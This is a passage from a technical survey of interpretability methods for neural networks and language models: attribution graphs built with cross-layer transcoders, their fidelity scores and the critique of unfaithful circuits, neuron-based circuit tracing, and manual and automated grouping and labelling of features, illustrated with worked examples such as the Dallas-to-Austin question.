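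The backward pass can also start at a hidden channel. One late channel in VGG-16, a convolutional classifier, seems to respond to an animal on a branch. For a photograph of a bee-eater, Achtibat and colleagues traced this channel's relevance to lower channels for horizontal wood, for something brown and knobby, and for colourful feathers and threads. In their graph of these links, each edge shows the percentage of the relevance that flows along it. The researchers named the channels by interpreting example images. They chose the images in which a channel had the most relevance rather than the highest activation, because a channel can be very active without contributing much to the class.

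In 2024 Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis presented the Visual Concept Connectome, which finds concepts at several layers and measures the links between them with directional derivatives, much as TCAV measures the link between a concept and a class. Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, since most later work on linking scores concerns language models. They also share a weakness. Many nonlinear steps separate two distant layers, so the size of a link depends on the propagation rule or on a gradient that holds only near one input.

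### Transcoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score called a logit for every token that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token's position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then processes each position separately. The MLP contains the neurons and their nonlinear rule.

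The features of a sparse autoencoder describe the activity at one place in the model. Linking one layer's features to the next layer's means going through an MLP, where the effect of one feature depends on which others are active. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) avoids this problem by training transcoders. A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at a time. It imitates the MLP's computation rather than only describing the result, as an autoencoder does. Each feature reads from and writes to the residual stream with fixed weights.

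Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this into the method that most current work follows. The group works at the AI company Anthropic and includes Olah. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = sum over all layers k ≤ ℓ of W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k

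Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ lists the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between predicted and real MLP outputs, plus a penalty on active features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. With the largest transcoders, an average of 88 features were active per token in the small model and 235 in Haiku, and the normalised reconstruction errors were about 11.5% and 21.7% respectively. They estimate that outside researchers would need about 210 hours on an H100, a processor for AI work, to train transcoders for an open model with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion.

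### The replacement model

Replacing every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction produces a replacement model, which copies the original rather poorly. For the small research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on easy tokens.

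To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make two more changes. They record the difference between the predicted and the real MLP output at every layer and position, and add it back as a constant called an error term. They also freeze the attention pattern, which is how much each position reads from each earlier one, and the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to control its size. Both keep the values they had when the original model processed the prompt.

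This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The match isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would make up the difference for any set of features. The changes are meant to simplify the links between features. With the attention pattern and the divisors fixed, one feature affects another only through weighted sums, until the receiving feature applies its threshold.

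### How the graph is computed

An attribution graph for one prompt has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the effective weight, the sum over all routes from s to t that don't pass through another feature. Some routes stay in the residual stream at one position, and others pass through attention heads to later positions. This is activation times gradient again, but here the gradient stays constant, so saturation can't hide a contribution as it did in the ReLU example. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its value before the threshold.

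Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A small invented graph for this completion might have nodes for the token "Dallas", a Texas feature, and the output "Austin", plus two error nodes.

| From | To | Edge | Share of the target's inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dallas | Texas | 3 | 0.6 |
| Error 1 | Texas | 2 | 0.4 |
| Texas | Austin | 5 | 0.5 |
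| Dallas | Austin | 2 | 0.2 |
| Error 2 | Austin | −3 | 0.3 |

The Texas feature has an activation of 3 + 2 = 5 and an effective weight of 1 on the Austin logit, so it adds 5 to that logit. To get the shares in the last column, we drop the minus signs and divide each edge by the sum of all edges into the same target.

"Dallas" affects "Austin" directly and through Texas. The strength of a path is the product of its shares, so the path through Texas has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Adding the direct path gives a total influence of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. For a graph with thousands of nodes, we can write the shares as a matrix A. Its square, A², then contains the strengths of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other node is

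B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. If the graph includes several possible next tokens, a node's influence on the output is the average of its influence on each of them, weighted by their probabilities.

An influence of 0.5 is not the predicted effect of an ablation. In the example, removing "Dallas" takes away its direct contribution of 2 and lowers the Texas feature from 5 to 2, which takes away another 3 (if 2 is still above the feature's threshold). The edges into "Austin" then add up to −1 instead of 4. Influence also ignores minus signs, so a node that suppresses the answer gets the same influence as one that supports it equally strongly. Influence is still useful for ranking. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, the rank correlation between one feature's influence on another and the measured size of the effect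 was 0.72.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the influence on the output. It then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share by the influence of its target, and keeps the top edges that make up 98% of the total. Ameisen and colleagues found that this typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They call the thresholds arbitrary. For one prompt that the model completes with part of an acronym, they show what different node thresholds do to the graph and to its completeness score, a measure of how much of the computation the features account for:

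| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough to take in at a glance leaves out much of the explanation. The simplified diagrams in *Circuit Tracing* leave out even more, because they also omit parts that were necessary but uninteresting, such as features for "this is a math problem". The paper does not measure how much of the model's behaviour those diagrams explain.

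### Replacement and completeness scores

An error node has an effect but no inputs, so a trace that reaches one cannot go back further. Two scores measure how often this happens. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens through features. In the example it is 0.5, the influence of "Dallas". The other 0.5 comes from the error nodes, 0.3 directly and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 through Texas.

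The completeness score gives partial credit to nodes that get some of their input from errors. It averages the share of input that doesn't come from errors across all nodes with inputs, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. "Austin" gets 0.7 of its input from sources other than errors and has a weight of 1. Texas gets 0.6 and has a weight of 0.5, its influence on "Austin". The score is (0.7 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) / 1.5, or about 0.67.

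Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for one example prompt, using transcoders with 10 million features on the small research model. The cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while a set of per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, had 0.78 and 0.37. We would expect longer paths to produce this gap in the replacement score. If 20% of the input at every step comes from errors, 64% of the influence remains after two steps but only 41% after four. On another prompt, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones.

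*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for cross-layer transcoders trained with an open-source library on two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These higher scores don't show that the transcoders are better than Anthropic's, because the models and prompts differ.

Averages also hide prompts on which the method fails completely. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled letters and odd capitals, the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace where the refusal came from.

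Neither score measures whether the features correspond to anything in the original model. A transcoder that reproduced every MLP output perfectly would leave no errors, so it would score 1 on both measures even if its features computed those outputs differently than the original MLPs do.

### Weights that hold for every prompt

Each attribution graph describes one prompt, while Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda wanted circuits that hold for any input. Part of every edge in a graph is the same for all inputs. When a feature acts on a later feature at the same position without passing through attention, its effect is its activation times a fixed number, called the virtual weight. For a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight is the dot product of what the source feature writes to the layers in between and what the target feature reads.

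Virtual weights alone are hard to interpret. With millions of features sharing the residual stream, many pairs have large weights by accident and are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues saw this when they listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, since many of them had no clear relation to games. They then multiplied each virtual weight V_ij, from source i to target j, by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

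E[a_j a_i] / E[a_j] × V_ij

where E is an average over many tokens. Far more of the strongest connections now made sense. But the correction relies heavily on which features occur together, and it can move a connection with a tiny weight to the top of the list. It also handles inhibition badly, because a feature that always suppresses another is never active at the same time.

### What the graphs leave out

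Because the attention pattern is fixed, an attribution graph can show that information moved from one position to another but not why. In the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a language model can predict the next word, "Sally", by finding the earlier "Aunt" and attending to the word after it. The graph for Haiku shows only "Sally" features at the earlier position promoting "Sally" at the end. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out how the model chose where to attend, which is the interesting part and was already understood in much simpler models.

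The problem is worse when the whole decision is made in the attention pattern. The researchers asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. According to the graph, the model answered B because of a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)". The graph doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Using other methods, they found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these are crucial, but they describe the rest of their account as conjecture.

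Attributing the attention pattern itself is harder because the pattern depends on pairs of features. An attention head computes how strongly one position attends to another by multiplying a query from the first position by a key from the second. If the query and key are both sums of features, their product is a sum over every pairing of a feature from one with a feature from the other. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions.

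Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns in terms of these pairs and add the results to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* reduces the number of terms by splitting the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable components. Some represent categories of meaning, and others represent which items in the text belong together. These methods are not yet standard, and Draye and colleagues still freeze attention and list attribution through it as future work.

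The graphs also leave out inactive features, which is the same problem as with the Irish setter and the missing spaniel. If a model answers a question because something suppressed its "can't answer" feature, that feature has an activation of zero and does not appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found such features in Haiku by comparing prompts about a known person with prompts about an invented one and looking at features active in at least one of the two. A researcher has to suspect that the feature is missing, or at least choose the right comparison, before the graph can include it.

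### Whether the replacement takes the model's route

Even without errors, a replacement model might reach the right answer by different steps from the original model. Georg Lange and colleagues argue that the training of cross-layer transcoders encourages this. They make the argument in a post on the forum LessWrong and a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, both titled *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*.

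They built a small network by hand so they would know its steps. It takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either true (+1) or false (−1), and computes whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Four neurons in the first layer check the two pairs. For instance, ReLU(a − b − 1) is 1 if a is true and b is false, and 0 otherwise. One neuron in the second layer adds up the four results and subtracts 1, so it is active only if both conditions hold.

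They then trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the network perfectly. The per-layer transcoders had second-layer features that took the first layer's results as input, as the real neuron does. The cross-layer transcoder had no active features in the second layer. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table, four of them for the four input combinations that make the answer true, and produced the final answer directly from them. A graph based on it would show the inputs producing the answer in one step, but the network depends on the intermediate results, since removing the link between its two layers breaks it.

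Lange and colleagues trace the shortcut to the sparsity penalty. Once a feature is active, writing to more layers adds little to the penalty, because the penalty depends on the combined length of everything the feature writes. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write one such vector have lengths that add up to 4.

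In the Dallas example, a transcoder with this bias might drop the Texas feature and give "Dallas" a direct share of 0.5. The total influence of "Dallas" would still be 0.5, but in the graph the model would appear to have memorised the answer instead of working it out through Texas.

Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features in layer 1. They see this mostly as a benefit, because the model seems to repeat and strengthen the same information and the graph needs to show it only once. They also observed Copenhagen and Denmark features activating each other in turn, which the cross-layer graph does not show. They write that if the original model does this too, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful.

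### Evidence from real language models

Nobody knows the true steps of a large language model, so the evidence there is less direct. In transcoders that Lange and colleagues trained on GPT-2, the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer version had similar numbers throughout. In graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contribution to the top output came from the first two layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whereas with per-layer transcoders the contribution grew steadily with depth. Both results fit the argument, but they would also occur if the cross-layer transcoder were working as intended, since merging repeated features into the earliest one also moves activity to early layers. The Gemma transcoders also came from two different sources, so other differences in training may have contributed.

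Their most concrete case is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma-2-2B has memorised. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph contained features for words about selling and features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features were also active at the expected place in 11 of 20 other texts with such lists, and in none of 20 control texts. Steering them against their normal direction changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. They found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, which suggested the model had just memorised the phrase.

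One reader of the post doubted that the difference matters if the lookup table gives the right output for every input, and proposed testing the toy transcoders on values other than +1 and −1. The researchers liked the test but replied that two procedures can agree on every input and still be different, as different methods of multiplication are. Another reader thought the licence case might only show that this transcoder had missed one feature. Lange and colleagues had suggested penalising what a feature writes to each layer separately, which removes the discount for writing to many layers. A reader who had tried this on Qwen 3, another language model, saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. The report is informal and the experiment was small, but it is some evidence against the explanation that the discount is the main cause.

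Per-layer transcoders can also be unfaithful, and Lange and colleagues concede that in the licence case the cross-layer graph might be right and the per-layer graph might contain invented steps. The objection is therefore proven for a toy network and plausible for real models. Training favours shortcuts, so a cross-layer graph with no intermediate step is weak evidence that the model takes none. The objection matters less when a step does appear, such as Texas between Dallas and Austin, because it appeared despite this pressure.

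Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the local replacement model imitates the original when they disturb both in the same way. One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. The differences grew considerably over later layers, so they treat graphs as a source of hypotheses and test these by intervening in the original model.

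### Tracing the model's own neurons

Another response is to do without transcoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's MLP neurons as the nodes, which requires no extra training and leaves no error nodes. Researchers had mostly avoided using neurons because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and graphs of neurons seemed to need far more nodes than graphs of features.

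Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons. Many had used the MLP's output, which mixes its neurons together, instead of the neurons' activations. Using the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP, the method based on relevance propagation that did well in the GPT-2 test, then closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoder features.

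Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types, and tested the selected ones on 40 new pairs. They set all neurons outside the selected set to their average activations and computed

(preference with only the selected neurons − preference with none) / (preference of the full model − preference with none)

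where the preference is the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. A result of 1 means that the selected neurons are enough to reproduce the full preference. They also did the reverse and ablated only the selected neurons, where a result near 0 means that little of the preference remains. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. These tests ran on the original model, so they don't depend on a transcoder being faithful.

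Arora and colleagues still hold attention patterns and other nonlinear parts constant in the backward pass when they compute edges. Keeping 80% of the preference took about 100,000 edges, far too many for a person to read.

They also traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the same model. Attribution picked out 257 neurons. The researchers had already excluded 12 neurons by hand from all their circuits. From the 257 they selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that the Anthropic researchers found in a different model using transcoders. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made it name the capitals of other states. The researchers chose the steering strength separately for each group, which makes success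 easier to get. They also tried one "say a capital" neuron on 50 similar questions. In most of them, turning it down or up was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

The Texas step is less likely to be an artefact of transcoders because two models and two kinds of unit agree on it. Researchers still dispute whether neurons are generally as good as transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder did clearly better than neurons on all their measures, but they had kept only neurons above a certain activation. Arora and colleagues object that this omits the obvious comparison, running the same gradient-based tracing on all the neurons.

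Using neurons doesn't make the result easier to read, either. The "Dallas" group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group includes one for words ending in "un". A reasonably complete circuit also has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Arora and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for better ways of grouping and describing neurons, though they say their separate automated pipeline largely addresses this.

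## How graph nodes are grouped into named ideas

The nodes of an attribution graph are units with index numbers. To read a step such as "Dallas, therefore Texas" from the graph, someone has to decide which units stand for Texas, and there are usually several. A supernode is a named group of nodes that an annotator judges to stand for the same idea. The six groups of neurons in the circuit for the Dallas question are supernodes.

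Grouping nodes is slow. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports that circuits built from cross-layer transcoders contain thousands of nodes even for short prompts. Several hundred can remain after pruning, and Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that a researcher needs one to two hours to annotate one graph fully.

### What an annotator looks at and decides

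Annotators mostly look at the texts on which a feature is most active and at the output tokens it raises or lowers most. If a feature is active on the names of Texan cities and raises "Texas" and "TX", it goes into a "Texas" group. If it is active on words like "in" and "from" just before place names, and raises "Washington" and "Beijing", it probably belongs in a "say a capital" group. Annotators also use the prompt and the neighbouring features, and often work backwards from the output. *The Residual Stream*, a blog for users of the graph-hosting website Neuronpedia, describes building a smaller graph from one's own hypotheses about the model.

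The main evidence describes a feature by the token where it is active, although the feature may depend on much earlier words or affect much later ones. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this gap locality bias and measures it in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by attributing the activations of 128 neurons per layer to the preceding tokens. The last eight tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. An annotator who reads a short excerpt around the active token can therefore miss what caused the activation.

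The evidence also leaves several grouping choices open. In the Dallas graph, features for neighbouring states could form one group or several. Another feature in that graph is active on the word "capital" in texts about loans and capital markets. In the Dallas prompt, it might contribute to the idea of a capital city or only reflect the word's spelling, and text examples can't show which.

Reasonable annotators differ on how to group and name nodes. For a prompt asking which season follows spring, people made a general group for seasons and times of year, while Patel and colleagues' automatic method produced one called "say summer". The first name suggests that the model had identified the topic, and the second that it had already computed the answer.

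Annotators also leave out most of the graph. People who annotated 15 graphs for an open-source tracing library grouped an average of 34 features per graph. Such graphs have about 585 features at the pruning threshold that Patel and colleagues used.

### Grouping by description

Patel and colleagues handed the whole job to a language model, GPT-5 mini. They traced the small open model Gemma-2-2B with per-layer transcoders. For each feature, GPT-5 mini received five texts on which the feature is active, the output tokens that it promotes and suppresses most, and the prompt, and wrote a short description. It then grouped the descriptions in three phases:

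1. It read the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, proposed named groups, and left out features that seemed irrelevant.
2. It went through the remaining features in batches of 50, adding each to an existing group or leaving it out. It could start a new group, but only rarely.
3. It reviewed the result, merging equivalent groups, dropping irrelevant ones and moving misplaced features.

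In each phase it also saw the prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens. The instructions settle many choices that the data leave open. They limit names to five everyday words, exclude most grammatical patterns, and keep "Texas" separate from "say Texas". They also call for distinctions that matter to the prompt, so other Southern states may share a group while Texas gets its own. A graph with 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents to annotate, and one with 585 costs about 60 cents.

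To compare these groups with those in the 15 human-annotated graphs, Patel and colleagues had a language model describe each group and then ran two tests. In the feature test, a judge model is given the group's description and ten feature descriptions and must pick the one that belongs to the group. In the text test, the judge is given ten excerpts and must pick the five that activate features in the group. The wrong options come from ungrouped features in the same graph.

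| Source of the groups | Feature test | Text test | Features grouped per graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 34 |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 27 |
| GPT-5 mini, 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 49 |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 208 |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

Groups made by people and by GPT-5 mini scored practically the same on the text test, though people's groups were very slightly ahead with two other judge models. GPT-5 mini's groups did much better on the feature test, but that test favours them because GPT-5 mini formed them from the same kind of descriptions that the judge has to match, whereas people had other evidence.

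The wrong options probably affect the score too. If a person groups five basketball features and leaves ten others ungrouped, one of those ten can appear as a wrong option that also fits the description. When GPT-5 mini sorts every feature, few such cases remain, which could explain why its score rises to 93.4%. The automatic groups are probably about as coherent as human ones.

Patel and colleagues then wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, 50 with a US state as the unstated middle step and 50 with a country. The pipeline produced a group for the right state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, people found relevant features that the pipeline had failed to group. In the third, the pruned graph had no relevant features.

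GPT-5 mini had the prompt and could surely connect Dallas to Texas, so it may have been too quick to label a vague set of features "Texas". Its instructions were to name groups from the feature descriptions alone, but it also had the prompt when it wrote those descriptions. It did not invent a group for the one prompt without suitable features, which is reassuring, but that is only one case. Repeating the experiment with the prompt hidden would be a better check.

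They also changed the middle group's activity in Gemma. Setting it to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised that probability, including on prompts that the model originally got wrong. These groups do affect the answer, but the experiment supports the attribution more than the label, because suppressing any group that contributes strongly to an answer should lower that answer's probability, whatever the group is called.

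Because annotating a graph takes little work, researchers can also search many graphs for interesting ones. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 sentence fragments from Wikipedia, had another language model rate them, and read the ten most promising, of which they found two interesting. In one, the text was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and the next word was "Fork". Groups related to rivers were active although the text doesn't mention water, and Gemma continued the text with "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead. The features might also reflect that "North Fork" is a common name for a river, and they report no intervention to distinguish the two explanations.

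### Coherent groups that miss the mechanism

The pipeline's groups failed to reveal how language models do addition. Earlier research had found that the models add numbers along two parallel paths, one that computes single digits exactly and one that estimates the size of the sum. Patel and colleagues annotated about 200 addition prompts to see whether their groups would reveal these paths. For 114 + 405 and 60 + 90, the groups had names such as "plus sign", "digit tokens" and "digits and currency".

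Patel and colleagues had a language model classify all 1,885 group names. It classified 65% as naming something visible in the prompt, 29% as naming a number to be output, and only 12 (under 1%) as describing a step of the arithmetic. On 20 of these graphs, the groups still scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test. The researchers conclude that the tests measure whether a group is coherent, and that a coherent group need not reveal anything about how the model works.

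One likely reason for the failure is that the pipeline ignores a feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its links to other features. Two features that are both active on numbers can have very similar text examples even if one reads a digit and the other compares sizes.

Text descriptions also worked less well for the model's own neurons than for transcoder features. On the 100 capital prompts, GPT-5 mini placed 60.2% of the features in groups but only 21.6% of the neurons. For the question about the state containing Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the features but not among the neurons. Many neurons may have no clean description, at least not one based on the texts that activate them.

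### Grouping by role in the prompt

Arora and colleagues, who had traced the Dallas question through Llama's neurons, group neurons by what they do on the prompts under study. Their pipeline, ADAG, calculates an attribution profile for each neuron on each prompt, which consists of two lists of numbers. The first, the input attribution, is how much each prompt token contributes to the neuron's activation, and the second, the output contribution, is how much the neuron contributes to the logits of the most likely next tokens. ADAG calculates both using activation times gradient.

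Two neurons belong together if they respond to the same words and push the output in the same direction. For each prompt, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of the two input lists, a, and of the two output lists, c. It replaces negative values with zero and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

The harmonic mean of the two similarities is low unless both are high. With a = 0.9 and c = 0.3, it is 0.54 / 1.2 = 0.45, while the ordinary average is 0.6. Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", but one supports "Austin" and the other suppresses it, so that a = 1 and c = −0.4. The ordinary average of these similarities is 0.3, but the harmonic mean is 0. If the two neurons were in the same group, their effects would partly cancel whenever someone steered the group.

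ADAG averages the similarities over all prompts where both neurons appear in the graph and then applies spectral clustering. This treats the neurons as a network in which similar ones have strong links, and looks for a division that cuts as little link strength as possible while keeping the groups reasonably balanced. If S is the table of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total similarity, the method computes

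L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

The eigenvectors of L with the k smallest eigenvalues give each neuron k coordinates, and an ordinary clustering algorithm sorts the neurons into k groups by these coordinates. The researcher chooses k, which determines how fine-grained the groups are.

On prompts about state capitals, Arora and colleagues sorted neurons into either 16 or 64 groups. With 64, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs for simpler clustering methods. But the groups were not sharply separated: their silhouette score, which is 1 for well-separated groups and about 0 when neurons lie on the border between groups, was 0.19 with 64 groups and 0.07 with 16. The boundaries of a supernode therefore depend partly on the method used to draw them.

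To name a group, ADAG averages its neurons' profiles and has a language model, the explainer, describe the result. A second language model, the simulator, uses only the description and the prompts to predict the numbers in the profile. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real numbers. ADAG generates several descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score.

Arora and colleagues compared these labels with an expert's on eight groups from the Dallas circuit that people had chosen by hand. Both the expert and the explainer saw the same examples. These are the scores for three of the groups and the mean of all eight:

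| Group | Inputs, expert | Inputs, automatic | Outputs, expert | Outputs, automatic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| state | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The automatic labels match the expert's on inputs and score higher on outputs. Some of the advantage may come from selection, because each automatic label was chosen as the best of 20 by the same score the table reports. For outputs, the same language model was also both explainer and simulator, and it may interpret its own phrasing more accurately than a person's.

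When ADAG also did the grouping, ablating most of the 64 groups hardly changed the Dallas answer, but a few had effects that fit their names. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the group "capital city first token", its top answer was "Texas". Without "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Oklahoma City is the capital of a neighboring state, so this change is better evidence for the label than a drop in the right answer alone.

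The name "Dallas Texas" also shows that grouping can hide evidence of how the model works. Human annotators had made separate groups for Dallas and Texas, and the link between them was the evidence that the model works in two steps. If one group contains both ideas, that link is inside the group and no longer appears in the graph. Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to prompts that lead the model to give harmful medical advice, and found groups of neurons they could steer to make such answers more or less common.

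### Labels as logical formulas

Labels in ordinary language are often vague. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found the phrase "related to" in over 30% of a large collection of neuron descriptions written by GPT-4. Another description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, may work better.

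Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, had already tried something similar. They described the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier with formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The building blocks were 1,105 concepts that people had marked, pixel by pixel, in a collection of photographs. A neuron counted as active on the 0.5% of pixels where its activation was highest. The score of a formula is its intersection over union:

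IoU = pixels where the neuron is active and the formula is true / pixels where at least one of these holds

Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels, water covers 150, and the two overlap on 50. The union has 200 pixels, so the IoU of "water" is 50/200 = 0.25. If 60 of the water pixels are blue and the neuron is active on only 5 of those, "water AND NOT blue" covers 90 pixels and shares 45 with the neuron. Its IoU is 45/145, or about 0.31, so it describes the neuron better than "water" does.

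Mu and Andreas can't test every possible formula, so they start with single concepts, keep the ten best, extend each by another concept, and keep the ten best again, repeating this up to a chosen length. Lengthening the formulas from one concept to ten raised the mean IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring". The longer formula added baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, so "bullring" was a misleading name for a neuron that detects sports grounds.

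An IoU of 0.099 is still low, partly because of the threshold. A neuron that is active on 0.5% of pixels can't score above 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of them, even if all its active pixels fall within the concept. The labels also depend on which concepts people happened to mark. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, for which the collection had no label. The formula makes the label precise, but a person still had to decide whether it described one idea. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% combined concepts in a meaningful way, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

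They also applied the method to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The better a formula described a neuron there, the less accurate the network was when that neuron was active (the correlation was −0.60). Many of these neurons had learned shortcuts, such as responding when the first sentence contains "man" and the second doesn't. Simple rules like this are easy to describe and often lead to wrong answers. In the scene classifier, the correlation was positive (0.31).

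### What a good label score shows

A good label score shows that someone who knows only the label can predict the unit's activity on the test examples. This is useful evidence that the named property is detectable there, but it does not establish that the label fits other examples or that the network relies on the idea.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The descriptions covered about 300,000 neurons, and each had a score for how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activity from it. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 descriptions that scored at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%. For each description, they collected new sentences that contained something it covered, to check whether the neuron activated, and others that activated the neuron, to check whether the description fit.

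The neurons were active on only 64% of the cases that their descriptions covered. Of the cases that activated them, only 50% fit the description. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday". The descriptions still scored 0.56 on a measure that combines both percentages, while random pairings of labels and neurons scored zero.

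The original score missed these errors because it used only ten texts per neuron, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. For example, a neuron might respond only to "2000" but be labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts does, so the label will almost always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

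Huang and colleagues tested whether a network relies on a set of neurons for an idea, using prompts whose answer depends on that idea. For example, if the neurons represent years, copying their activations from "The year after 2000 is" into the run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. The actual tasks involved numbers, verb tenses and the capitals of countries. Neurons chosen for their labels generally did no better than the same number of random neurons. Those with labels about numbers did somewhat better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen because their activity correlated with the idea.

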